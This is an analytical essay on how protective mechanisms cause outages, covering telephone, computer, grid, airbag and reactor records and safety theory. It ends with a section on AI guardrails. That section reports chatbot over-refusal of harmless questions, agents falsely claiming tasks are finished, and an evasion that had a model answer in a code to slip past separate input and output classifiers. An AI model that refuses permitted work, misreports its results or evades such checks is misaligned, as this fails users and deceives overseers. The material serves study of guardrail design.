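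These 31 failures made up a tenth of all outages but only 1.5 percent of customer-minutes. They lasted less than half as long as other software failures. Kuhn thinks software outages were short partly because of the recovery software itself, and partly because staff watched the switches around the clock and could often restore one by restarting it.

The figure for overloads is probably too high. An overloaded exchange keeps the calls in progress and refuses only new ones, but the reports count every customer it serves. Among causes the companies could control (their own staff, hardware and software), recovery-mode failures account for 18 percent of outages and 6 percent of customer-minutes.

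### Computers and internet services

Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) examined 166 outages of computers made by Tandem, which duplicated the important parts so that no single fault would stop the machine. Gray set aside 59 that came from new products with recurring problems. Of the rest, people maintaining, operating or configuring the system caused 42 percent, software 25 percent, hardware 18 percent, and the environment, including power cuts, 14 percent.

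Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) studied three large websites in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* Operator error was the leading cause of failure at two of them, and configuration mistakes were the largest group of these errors. Neither study has a category for failures caused by protection mechanisms, so some that involved a wrong timeout or a botched switch to a backup may be counted as human error.

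*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi and colleagues, 2016) covers 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 and examines why services without a single point of failure still went down. Redundancy works only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and has a working backup. The study traces many of the outages to flaws in these steps. But it relied on news stories and public reports, which often name no cause, so it can't reliably show what share of outages protection mechanisms caused.

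The highest figure comes from *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan and colleagues, 2014), which studied a random sample of 198 user-reported failures in five data storage and processing systems, including Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92 percent of these, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly.

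Some of the mistakes were trivial. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error or only logged it. In 8 percent, it shut down the system in response to too many kinds of errors, and in 2 percent the programmers had never finished writing it. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures.

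### Power grids

Protective relays were involved "in one way or another" in 75 percent of major North American disturbances from 1984 through 1988, according to *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages*, an article by engineers at Virginia Tech and Cornell. In a common scenario, a hidden failure led to a needless trip during another disturbance.

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives a more recent count. In 2024, 34 of the 60 transmission events serious enough for analysis (57 percent) involved a misoperation, down from 46 of 70 (66 percent) in 2023. NERC partly credits the industry's efforts to reduce misoperations, but with so few events, chance alone could easily produce a difference this large.

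Most misoperations do not lead to such an event. Companies reported 1,085 misoperations in 2024, against 19,370 operations of protection systems, a rate of 5.6 percent. Even if each of the 34 events involved three misoperations, more than 90 percent of the year's total did not lead to one.

NERC published its report on 2025 in June 2026. The American Public Power Association (2026) summarizes it as finding the grid reliable, with growing risks from power plants, whose rate of unplanned outages rose to 9.2 percent from the usual 7 to 8 percent. Regional figures suggest that misoperation rates changed little in 2025:

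- In the west, WECC counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations in the last quarter, a rate of 4.3 percent. The rate for the whole of 2024 was 4.5 percent.
- In the Midwest, the 2024 rate was about 6 percent, the lowest in six years. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, projects a similar rate for 2025.
- In Texas, Texas RE (2026), the state's reliability organization, reports that rates are improving but that human performance is still the main cause of both misoperations and larger events.

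Sticht also divides the needless trips, which make up nearly all misoperations, by whether there was a fault elsewhere at the time. In 52 percent of all misoperations, a relay tripped needlessly during a fault on other equipment. In 43 percent, it tripped when there was no fault anywhere. Under the counterfactual test, a needless trip can amplify damage when there is already a fault and start it when there is none.

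### The counts side by side

| Record | Events counted | Period | Share | Meaning of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Downtime of exchange processors | Before 1978 | 35% | Recovery failed to detect or isolate a fault |
| Gray | 107 outages of Tandem computers | Seven months, mid-1980s | No figure | Protection has no category |
| Kuhn | 44 software outages in telephone switches | 1992–1994 | 70% | Software failed during recovery |
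| Kuhn | Customer-minutes lost in all large outages | 1992–1994 | 1.5% | The same 31 failures, by damage |
| Oppenheimer and colleagues | Failures of three websites | Published 2003 | No figure | Protection has no category |
| Yuan and colleagues | 48 catastrophic failures of data systems | Published 2014 | 92% | Software detected an error and handled it incorrectly |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages of internet services | 2009–2015 | No figure | Flaws in recovery recur, but many causes are unknown |
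| *Expose hidden failures* | Major grid disturbances | 1984–1988 | 75% | Relays were involved in some way |
| NERC | 60 transmission events | 2024 | 57% | At least one misoperation occurred |
| Sticht | Relay misoperations | 2016–2020 | 95.5% | The relay tripped when it should not have |

The shares range from 1.5 to 95.5 percent mainly because they measure different things. The last row, for example, describes how relays go wrong and doesn't show how often they cause blackouts.

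### "Involved in" and "caused by"

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes misoperations as contributing to transmission outages and tending to make their impact worse. This is a weaker claim than saying they cause the outages, and it's about as much as the grid counts can support. A relay may be involved because it started the trouble, because it disconnected a second line after lightning struck the first, or because it failed to act and a slower backup had to operate instead.

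The way NERC selects events also pushes its figure up. One of its criteria is the unexpected loss, contrary to design, of three or more major pieces of equipment in a single disturbance. Relays that work properly disconnect only the faulty piece, so an event that meets this criterion is likely to include a misoperation.

Sticht's breakdown allows a rough guess at the role relays played in the 34 events. If each event had one misoperation, and these resembled misoperations in general, relays would have started about 15 of the events and made an existing fault worse in about 18, or about 25 and 30 percent of all 60 events. Relays probably started fewer than 15, because a needless trip on an otherwise healthy grid seldom leads to a larger event.

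A relay started the blackout of November 9, 1965. It tripped a line near Niagara Falls that had no short circuit and could have carried that evening's load, so without the relay nothing would have failed at that moment. Once the four parallel lines had tripped as well, well over 1,000 megawatts that had been flowing toward Toronto surged south into New York. The networks there could not absorb the surge, so the size of the blackout also depended on their weakness.

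Most of today's grid records exist because of that blackout. Utilities formed the first regional reliability council in 1966 and NERC in 1968, though NERC's standards remained voluntary until 2007. In a modern count of misoperations, the relay's first trip in 1965 would be one entry among more than a thousand that year, counted the same as a needless trip that no customer noticed.

NERC tries to correct for this by giving each misoperation an impact score from about 0.3 to 1, based on the voltage, the type of equipment, the kind of misoperation and its cause. The score estimates how serious such a misoperation tends to be, not how many customers lost power in a particular case. It goes up when the cause is unknown, because a company that doesn't know the cause can't prevent a repeat.

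### Missed actions counted as harm

Toy's 35 percent comes closest to showing that protection is the main source of failure, but his definition of deficient recovery mostly covers failures to act. In the earlier model of a duplicated pair, only half the mishandled failures were outages that a single processor would not have had. If the same was true of Bell's downtime, deficient recovery caused 17 or 18 percent of it and failed to prevent a similar share. As a cause, it would then rank behind both staff mistakes and hardware. However, some of the staff mistakes should be attributed to having a spare. For example, Toy's technician who pulls out the wrong circuit pack could not have made this mistake in an exchange without a standby.

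Yuan and colleagues' 92 percent also shrinks when only failures caused by the error handling itself are counted. Code that ignores an error fails to protect the system, but removing that code wouldn't have helped, whereas code that shuts down a whole cluster over a minor error does the damage itself. Such shutdowns account for 8 percent of the catastrophic failures, or about four of the 48. More than half of the 48 involved mistakes specific to one system, and the published categories don't show how many of those mistakes did harm rather than merely failing to help.

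Kuhn's recovery-mode failures are the hardest to classify. A switch enters recovery because something has already gone wrong. If a software error then stops it, the outage may be longer or shorter than it would have been without recovery software, and the reports don't contain enough detail to tell which.

### Why better protection looks worse

Outage records contain only the failures that protection did not stop or that it caused. As protection improves and stops more failures, the ones it causes make up a larger share of the recorded outages.

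Suppose a system has 1,000 faults a year that would each cause an outage without protection, and that its protection causes five outages a year by acting needlessly.

| Faults handled correctly | Outages from faults that got through | Outages caused by protection | Total | Protection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 105 | 5% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5 | 6 | 83% |

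In the last row, protection causes five of the six outages, yet the system is at its most reliable. If N is the number of faults, c the share handled correctly and F the number of outages caused by needless action, protection's share of outages is F/[F + N(1−c)]. Its net benefit is Nc−F, or 994 fewer outages a year in the last row. The high share is still useful to an engineer because it shows that better detection would prevent at most one more outage, while reducing needless actions could prevent five.

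The share of outages "involving" protection would be even less informative here. It is 100 percent in all three rows, because the protection always either missed the fault or caused the outage.

The same arithmetic helps explain why recovery ranked so high as a cause of outages in Bell's exchanges, where duplication and fast repair had made hardware outages rare. Without duplication, the total would have been much larger, and hardware would have accounted for a much larger share of it.

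Misoperation rates can mislead too, because they rise when the number of operations falls. In the northeastern region, the rate rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Misoperations went up from 145 to 191, but operations went down from 1,752 to 1,559. NERC thinks the drop in operations may reflect better weather and tree trimming. With 2023's number of operations, the 2024 rate would have been 10.9 percent. One company had also changed what it reported.

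### Events missing from the records

When a fuse blows in time, nobody reports the fire it prevented. Grid companies keep better records than most, because they count the times their protection operated correctly. Applying Sticht's percentages to 2024 gives about 49 cases in which protection failed to trip or tripped slowly, against some 18,000 correct operations, or one for every 370. But nobody records what each correct operation prevented, which could be anything from a flicker to a burned-out transformer.

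Gray found an unusually direct record of prevented failures. Tandem's computers ran important programs in pairs, so that a backup could take over if the first copy crashed. In the error logs of one such program, which managed printing, only one of 132 software faults would happen again when the program repeated the same step. The backup could survive the other 131, which would not appear in a list of outages.

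The rules for counting misoperations also leave out some failures. If a relay misoperates several times within 24 hours, the company records it once. A broken part doesn't count as long as the protection as a whole worked correctly, so if a relay's backup fails unnoticed, that failure stays out of the data until the relay fails too. A slow trip counts only if it caused protection on other equipment to operate.

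The misoperation count also covers only the grid's own equipment, so it omits data centers' protective systems, which can switch the centers to backup power when the grid voltage dips. If these systems react too readily, the grid suddenly has too much power. In 2025, data centers twice reduced their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts at once, according to the American Public Power Association.

### Airbags: both sides of the account

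Car airbags are one of the few safety mechanisms for which researchers have estimated both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States through 2017. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. That is roughly 170 lives saved for each death caused, though the two figures cover different periods.

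The two figures come from different methods. Investigators identified the deaths caused by airbags one at a time. In a low-speed crash, an occupant would normally survive with almost no injury without the airbag, so investigators can easily attribute a fatal airbag injury to the airbag. They would probably attribute the same injury in a severe crash to the crash itself, so the count is likely to be too low.

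Nobody can be certain that an airbag saved a particular person, so statisticians compare death rates with and without airbags. Many cars of the early 1990s had an airbag only for the driver, so researchers could compare a driver who had an airbag with a passenger who didn't in the same crash. If airbags reduce the risk of death in some type of crash by 12 percent, and 880 people with airbags die in such crashes, then 880/0.88 = 1,000 would have died without airbags, so the airbags saved 120. The comparison includes deaths caused by airbags, so the 120 is a net figure.

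Averages like this can hide harm to one group. Braver and colleagues (1997) found that passenger airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes overall but raised the risk for children under ten in the front seat by about a third. Early airbags inflated with enough force to stop an unbelted adult, and small children were often sitting too close. Nearly 90 percent of the deaths in low-speed crashes involved vehicles made before 1998. Carmakers then reduced the force and later added sensors that switch the passenger airbag off for a child. Safety campaigns also told parents to put children in the back.

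Airbags can also be defective. The Japanese company Takata made inflators whose propellant deteriorated in heat and humidity, which caused some of them to explode and throw metal at the occupants. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States. The defect was a hidden failure, since an inflator with bad propellant looks like any other until a crash sets it off.

A count of the kind NERC keeps would be almost no help in judging airbags, because nearly every fatal frontal crash in a modern car involves one, whether it saved someone else in the car, made no difference or caused the death. Researchers could estimate the effect of airbags because they had millions of similar cars with and without them. Engineers have no comparable group of national grids without relays, or of telephone exchanges without a spare, so they have to use models, experiments and single incidents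 to estimate how much damage would occur without protection.

### Most outages or most damage

"Main source" can mean the cause of the most outages or the cause of the most harm, and these are often different. Recovery-mode software errors caused about one in ten of the telephone outages Kuhn studied but one in 70 of the customer-minutes of outage. On the grid, misoperations occur in more than half of the transmission events NERC analyzes, yet NERC considers major weather events the greatest risk to reliability. In 2024, Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck within two weeks of each other, put more than 400 pieces of transmission equipment out of service and left over 4.7 million customers without power.

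Measures of harm depend heavily on rare, very large events, which a short record may miss. Kuhn's data begin two years after AT&T's recovery software brought down much of its long-distance network for nine hours. The outages in his two-year record total about 17 billion customer-minutes. A nine-hour outage counted as affecting 32 million customers would exceed that total by itself, and AT&T then handled most of the country's long-distance calls. If the record had started in 1990, recovery software might have ranked as the largest cause of damage instead of nearly the smallest.

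Grid statistics show a similar effect. In an ordinary year, weather does more harm than relays, but relays contributed to the blackouts of 1965 and 2003, rare failures that spread across several states. Over a long enough period, protection's share of the damage could be much higher than in any single annual report, though nobody has added up the damage from protection and from other causes.

The evidence that protection is the main source of failure is strongest for the failures that remain in systems with good redundancy. Deficient recovery was the largest category in Bell's processors, and faulty error handling was part of nearly all the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. The evidence that protection itself does the harm is much weaker, because in many of those cases the protection failed to act. Nothing in the records is evidence that systems would be better off without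 protection. Kuhn noted that some researchers had found recovery mechanisms to reduce dependability by adding complexity, but the telephone network was available more than 99.999 percent of the time in the two years he studied, and he concluded that the added complexity can be worthwhile.

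## How damage by a safety mechanism differs from damage by an outside fault

Outage records help show how often protection causes failures, but not how those failures differ from others. When a disk breaks or a digger cuts a cable, one part stops working and the rest of the system, including its protection, usually keeps working. A faulty safety mechanism tends to behave differently in six ways. Other faults can share any of these differences (an ordinary software update can also reach every machine at once), and few safety mechanisms show all six. These differences matter for testing because breaking hardware at random, a common form of fault injection, is bad at exposing them.

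### Six properties and how to test for them

A broken part can usually only stop doing its own job. A safety mechanism can often stop or override the whole system, as MCAS did when it pushed the 737 MAX's nose down against the pilots' commands. To find out how much harm it can do, testers have to trigger the mechanism when nothing is wrong and check whether people can stop it. Random hardware faults seldom trigger it this way, because most of them break something the mechanism is supposed to respond to.

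Many protections can also fail on many machines at once, because every machine runs the same design. A single CrowdStrike rule file, for example, crashed millions of computers. Breaking machines at random won't reproduce this kind of failure, because independent faults almost never hit every copy at once. Engineers can test for it by sending the same bad file to every copy at once, including spares, on a closed network.

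A defect in a safety mechanism, such as a stuck timer in a relay, can stay hidden until the mechanism has to act. If a random test breaks that timer, nothing trips, and the fault looks harmless. It shows up only when a second fault occurs, such as a short circuit on the next line. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of broken parts, so testers can't rely on chance to find the right pair. They have to break the protection deliberately and then create the disturbance it guards against.

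Safety mechanisms also often act when a system is already strained, and some add to the strain, as retries do when servers are overloaded. If a service runs close to its limit for 1 percent of the year, or roughly 88 hours, about 99 in 100 randomly timed faults will fall outside those hours. Testers therefore need to inject faults at peak load, with some spare capacity already removed.

Operators tend to trust a safety mechanism and suspect it last. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack while a file from their own bot detection was bringing down the network. This trust depends on a good record, since staff learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Automated hardware fault tests can't measure it because no operators are involved, and neither can a drill with a broken part, because the staff are right to look for one. A more useful drill makes the safety mechanism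 itself malfunction and times how long the staff take to suspect it.

A working safety mechanism can hide the faults it compensates for, as error-correcting memory does while it wears out. Cook writes in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems "run as broken systems", kept going by redundancy and by people who work around the flaws. If testers repair everything between experiments, they test each random fault only on a system with all its spares intact. To find out whether a mechanism hides faults, they have to leave the faults in place, add more, and check that each one raises an alarm.

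### A safety plate in the Fermi 1 reactor

The Fermi 1 reactor, near Newport, Michigan, used liquid sodium coolant, which entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through bundles of fuel called subassemblies. According to the nuclear engineer David Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, someone pointed out late in the design that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom and restart the chain reaction. So engineers added a cone-shaped structure to spread the fuel out. They covered it with six zirconium plates, because zirconium melts at a higher temperature than steel. Each plate was about a millimeter thick, and three screws held it to the structure.

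Two of the plates came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up toward the core. In June 1966, the sodium leaving some subassemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than that leaving others. By August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. Staff thought the temperature sensors might be faulty, so they moved four subassemblies to new positions to see whether the fuel or the sensors caused the high readings.

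The operators restarted the Fermi 1 reactor on October 4. *Outline of Fuel Melting Incident and Subsequent Work on the Enrico Fermi* (Tashimo, 1970) puts its output by the next afternoon at about 31 megawatts, which was some 15 percent of its licensed power. Some temperatures were still too high, and the operators noticed that they had withdrawn the control rods farther than this power level should have required. Radiation alarms sounded at 3:09 PM, and the operators shut the reactor down. Fuel in two subassemblies had partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fermi, Unit 1* records no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

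Low power gave little protection because the blockage was almost complete. Costello (1968), a monthly report on the plant in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, cites an estimate that melting required the loss of 95 to 96 percent of the sodium flow. At 5 percent of the normal flow, the sodium would have to warm up 20 times as much to carry away the same heat. The blockage was probably less complete in August, when the reactor ran at half power for 60 hours.

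Investigators did not identify the loose object as one of the plates until January 1968. After removing it in March, they held it against a model of the coolant inlets. It blocked at most 92 percent of the flow through one opening and 30 percent through the next, while a slightly flattened copy blocked 97 percent of both. Costello considered this reasonable confirmation that the plate had caused the blockage, since it might have bent during removal. But in November, after draining the vessel, workers found a second plate missing from a spot hidden by fuel. This plate was flatter than the first, and in the later report, Costello (1969) judged it more likely to have caused the blockage, though nobody knew when it had come loose.

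D₀ was almost certainly zero, because without the plates nothing would have blocked the sodium. The plates also had no benefit to offset the damage. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that engineers later found that the accident the plates were meant for, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible. Workers removed the remaining plates, and the reactor restarted in 1970.

Fermi 1 has only some of the six properties. The plate had no authority to stop or override anything, and did its damage by being in the wrong place. It concealed no other faults, and it blocked the flow during a routine increase in power, not an emergency. Dormancy fits better, since nobody noticed the second plate was missing until two years after the accident. Trust fits only partly. Staff suspected first the sensors and then the fuel before anyone thought of the plates, but the sensors were protective equipment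 too. People seem to trust parts they have forgotten about, whether or not those parts are for safety.

A loose plate is an ordinary hardware fault, but a tester who simulated only pump, valve and sensor failures would have missed it. Lochbaum argues that reviewers could have prevented the meltdown by asking, during the design review, what would happen if a plate came loose.

### Perrow's case against add-ons

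The sociologist Charles Perrow used Fermi 1 as an example in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he argued that some systems are bound to have accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarize his theory. (They describe the reactor as "permanently disabled", although it ran again from 1970.)

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly forces changes in others. Perrow held that in systems with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and spread before anyone can stop them. Adding protections doesn't solve this, because each one makes the system more complex and may encourage people to take more risks. He concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident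 would be extremely serious.

In a later article in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, Perrow recommends designing safety measures in from the start, because add-ons are "disproportionately the source of accidents". The article's abstract offers examples of this but no count. Showing that add-ons cause a disproportionate number of accidents would require comparing their share of accidents with their share of the system's parts. If they made up 20 percent of the parts and started 30 percent of the accidents, they would cause one and a half times their share. A collection of accidents gives neither figure, because it leaves out the add-ons that never caused trouble and most of the accidents that began in ordinary pumps and pipes.

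In Kuhn's telephone outage data, software outages during recovery were 1.4 times as common as recovery code's share of the software would predict. This is rough evidence that recovery software in general is more prone to failure than other code. It doesn't test Perrow's claim, because the figures don't separate code added later from code in the original design.

Boeing added MCAS to a decades-old airframe, but Chernobyl's control rods and the shutdown rule in Ariane 5's guidance units were part of the original designs. It remains unproven that late additions cause a disproportionate share of these failures. Perrow's advice to be wary of them is still sensible, because reviewers may examine a small change on its own and assume that it doesn't affect the rest of the design.

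### Redundancy and well-run organizations

The political scientist Scott Sagan reached similar conclusions in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. There and in later work, he argued that redundancy can reduce safety. One reason is common-cause failure. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off each engine's oil plugs.

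Another reason is that people may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 90 percent of defects. Two equally careful inspectors whose mistakes are independent would catch 99 percent. If each relaxes and catches only 60 percent, together they catch 84 percent, worse than one careful inspector. The pair does better than the single inspector only if each catches more than about 68 percent.

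Redundancy can also encourage risk-taking. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because managers believed that if one rubber seal in a booster failed, a second would hold. The first seal's failure led to the second's, which destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew.

High-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organizations that seemed to do hazardous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid operators. *High reliability organizations* lists features the researchers found in common, such as leaders who put safety first, constant training, and learning from near misses. The researchers count redundancy as a strength. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops landing aircraft, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off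 a landing. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe also advise paying attention to weak signals of trouble, and doing so might have saved Fermi 1 in the summer of 1966.

Dulac and colleagues find this evidence weak. Roberts calls an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if a disaster is possible in any second, an organization that has a disaster every day still meets the definition. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for particular activities, and they note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high.

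They also argue that these organizations are a poor test of Perrow's theory because their systems are loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the airspace into sectors, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Perrow would expect such systems to be safe. This is a good objection, but the high-reliability researchers can reply that air traffic control is loosely coupled because people designed it that way and keep it that way, so good organization can remove some of the danger Perrow describes.

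Perrow chooses cases that ended in accidents, and the high-reliability researchers choose organizations with good safety records, so neither can tell how often the same design or practice led to the opposite result.

### Leveson: accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and one of Dulac's coauthors, rejects both positions. The 2011 paper criticizes both for treating redundancy as the only way to handle risk. Redundancy protects against random failures, but many accidents happen when every part works as specified. When NASA's *Mars Polar Lander* unfolded its legs during its descent in 1999, the movement produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, and a second copy of the software would have done the same.

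Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify the constraints that keep a system safe, then ask who or what enforces each one, from automatic controllers up to managers and regulators, and whether those controllers have an accurate picture of the system. At Fermi 1, one constraint was that enough sodium had to reach every subassembly. The operators had readings showing that it might not, but they attributed them to faulty sensors rather than blocked fuel. The design reviewers had also failed to enforce the constraint when they approved the plates.

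System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a related method for finding hazards in advance, is used to identify unsafe actions, including those that occur when nothing is broken. MIT's publications list describes a 2025 thesis by Wataru Suzuki that applied STPA to semi-automatic trains in Japan. One hazard it identified was that a train could depart with an undetected passenger between the train and the platform doors, even with no component failing. Injecting random hardware faults would be unlikely to expose this hazard.

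In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) proposes using the systems approach in health care and contrasts it with high-reliability practice and with Safety-II, a school that studies why work usually goes right. She credits the approach with significantly reducing accident rates in aviation and other industries. But aircraft, training and regulation have also improved, so falling accident rates alone don't show how much the approach contributed.

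A safety mechanism can be a cause of an accident that arises from a whole system of controls, because the counterfactual test doesn't require a single cause. Cook comes close to denying this. He argues that several flaws have to combine before a complex system fails, so naming a single root cause is "fundamentally wrong". At Fermi 1, the meltdown would not have happened without the loose plate, and probably would not have happened if the staff had believed the sensors. Both the plate and the staff's disbelief were causes, and replacing the screws would have dealt only with the plate.

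Cook also warns that repairs after an accident usually make a system more complex. Fermi 1's owners simplified the reactor by removing the plates, but they also added guards at the coolant inlets of many subassemblies and a monitor for detecting damaged fuel, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). The committee considered the guards an improvement. Later designs reduced the need for such additions. Touran (2022) notes that most inlets since Fermi 1 have had holes in their sides, so a loose object can't easily cover them all.

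Perrow's and Leveson's recommendations are closer than their theories suggest. Perrow's article recommends dividing systems into units with monitored links between them, even if the systems become somewhat less efficient, and Dulac and colleagues also recommend simpler, more loosely coupled designs. Perrow doubted that such changes could make the most dangerous systems acceptable, while Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. That was right for Fermi 1's plates, but nobody can remove lightning from the path of a power line, so a grid still needs relays.

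## AI guardrails: false blocks, delays and outages

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also face a hazard they cannot easily remove. A model that is good at helping students with chemistry is also of some use to someone trying to make a poison. Developers therefore add guardrails to prevent harmful uses, but these also block some harmless requests, use computing power and sometimes break.

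### The layers around a model

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A request can meet several guardrails on its way to a finished reply or action:

| Layer | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inside the model | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests |
| Input classifier | Before the reply starts | Blocks a request that looks harmful |
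| Output classifier | While the model writes | Stops a harmful reply partway |
| Permission check | Between the model and a tool | Blocks an action, such as deleting a file, or asks a person |
| Monitor | Alongside the work or afterwards | Looks for trouble across many steps and raises an alarm or stops the run |
| Fallback | After another layer raises a flag | Sends the request to a different model instead of refusing it |

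Refusal training adds no separate part that can crash, so operators don't have to choose between failing open and failing closed. But a mistake in the training is built into every copy of the model, and correcting it usually takes more training. A classifier is a second model, usually smaller, that scores text for particular kinds of harm. Operators can change it without changing the main model, but they have to decide what happens to requests when it fails to return a score.

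Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that AI agents need layers outside the model because training only makes bad behavior less likely. They also want a check that accepts a task as finished only when there is evidence, such as a test result. They found something like it documented in 2 of the 12 agent systems they examined. Such a check would catch agents that falsely claim success, but it would also hold up finished work whenever the evidence was missing or in the wrong format.

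### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Early chatbots often refused questions because of a single word. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this with 250 harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble dangerous ones. They tested two of the chatbots with and without safety instructions in the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's message.

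| Model | Safety instructions | Refused outright | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 | None | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Guardrail prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | Standard system prompt | 6.4% | 2% |

Each pair uses the same model, so the difference comes from the instructions. The instructions raised Llama 2's outright refusals from 35 questions to 95, and Mistral's from 2 to 24. With its original prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of 25 questions about violence in games, sports and similar settings. Its refusals often included a statement that the setting was harmless. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after an early version of these results and other criticism.

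The instructions also reduced Mistral's compliance with harmful questions. Without them, it complied with even the most unsafe of the 200 harmful questions that the researchers wrote for comparison. GPT-4 came closest to answering harmless questions while refusing harmful ones. It refused all but one of the harmful questions, and 13 of its 16 outright refusals of harmless questions concerned private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

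OR-Bench, published by Justin Cui and colleagues in 2024, extended the idea to 80,000 machine-written prompts and many more models. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9.

Both tests use questions chosen to cause mistakes, so a 38 percent refusal rate on XSTest doesn't mean that users had 38 percent of their questions refused. Measuring what users experience requires ordinary traffic. The models tested are also old.

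### False blocks in ordinary traffic

Anthropic has published such figures for its constitutional classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. A language model generates example conversations from this list, and the developers train the classifiers on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that was very hard to get past but refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then greatly expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and used more varied training examples. After these changes, a system covering the same weapons as the prototype refused about 1.74 percent. A narrower system, for chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage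 points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this figure is rough because it represents only about 19 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system would have refused 0.05 percent of live traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. The figure comes from a "shadow" deployment in December 2025, which recorded the classifiers' decisions without enforcing them.

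The paper compares the new design's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent, which overstates the new design's benefit. In the paper's side-by-side comparison, the previous generation of classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073 percent. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore came before the new design, through better training or different thresholds.

Nearly all of the refused requests are probably harmless, because so few people seek help with such weapons. But the refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If one exchange in 200 concerned chemistry or biology, and every refusal fell on those exchanges, an average refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean that 10 percent of them were refused.

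### Computing cost and delay

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. One read only the request and the other only the reply, so attackers had the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the request.

Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply alongside the request. It needed a larger model for reading replies and used 50% more compute than the previous generation. They then reduced the compute in two steps.

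The first step was to have a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about a third of a unit. The small one flags about a tenth of exchanges, so together they average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that, so it was the one to make more efficient.

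The second step replaced it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computed while writing. The probe takes almost no compute to run. It flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, so compute falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found by testers |
|---|---|---|---|
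| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system adds less than 1 percent to the model's computation, assuming the previous generation added about 24 percent, as the 2025 system did. But the last step raised refusals from 36 to 50 per 100,000 exchanges.

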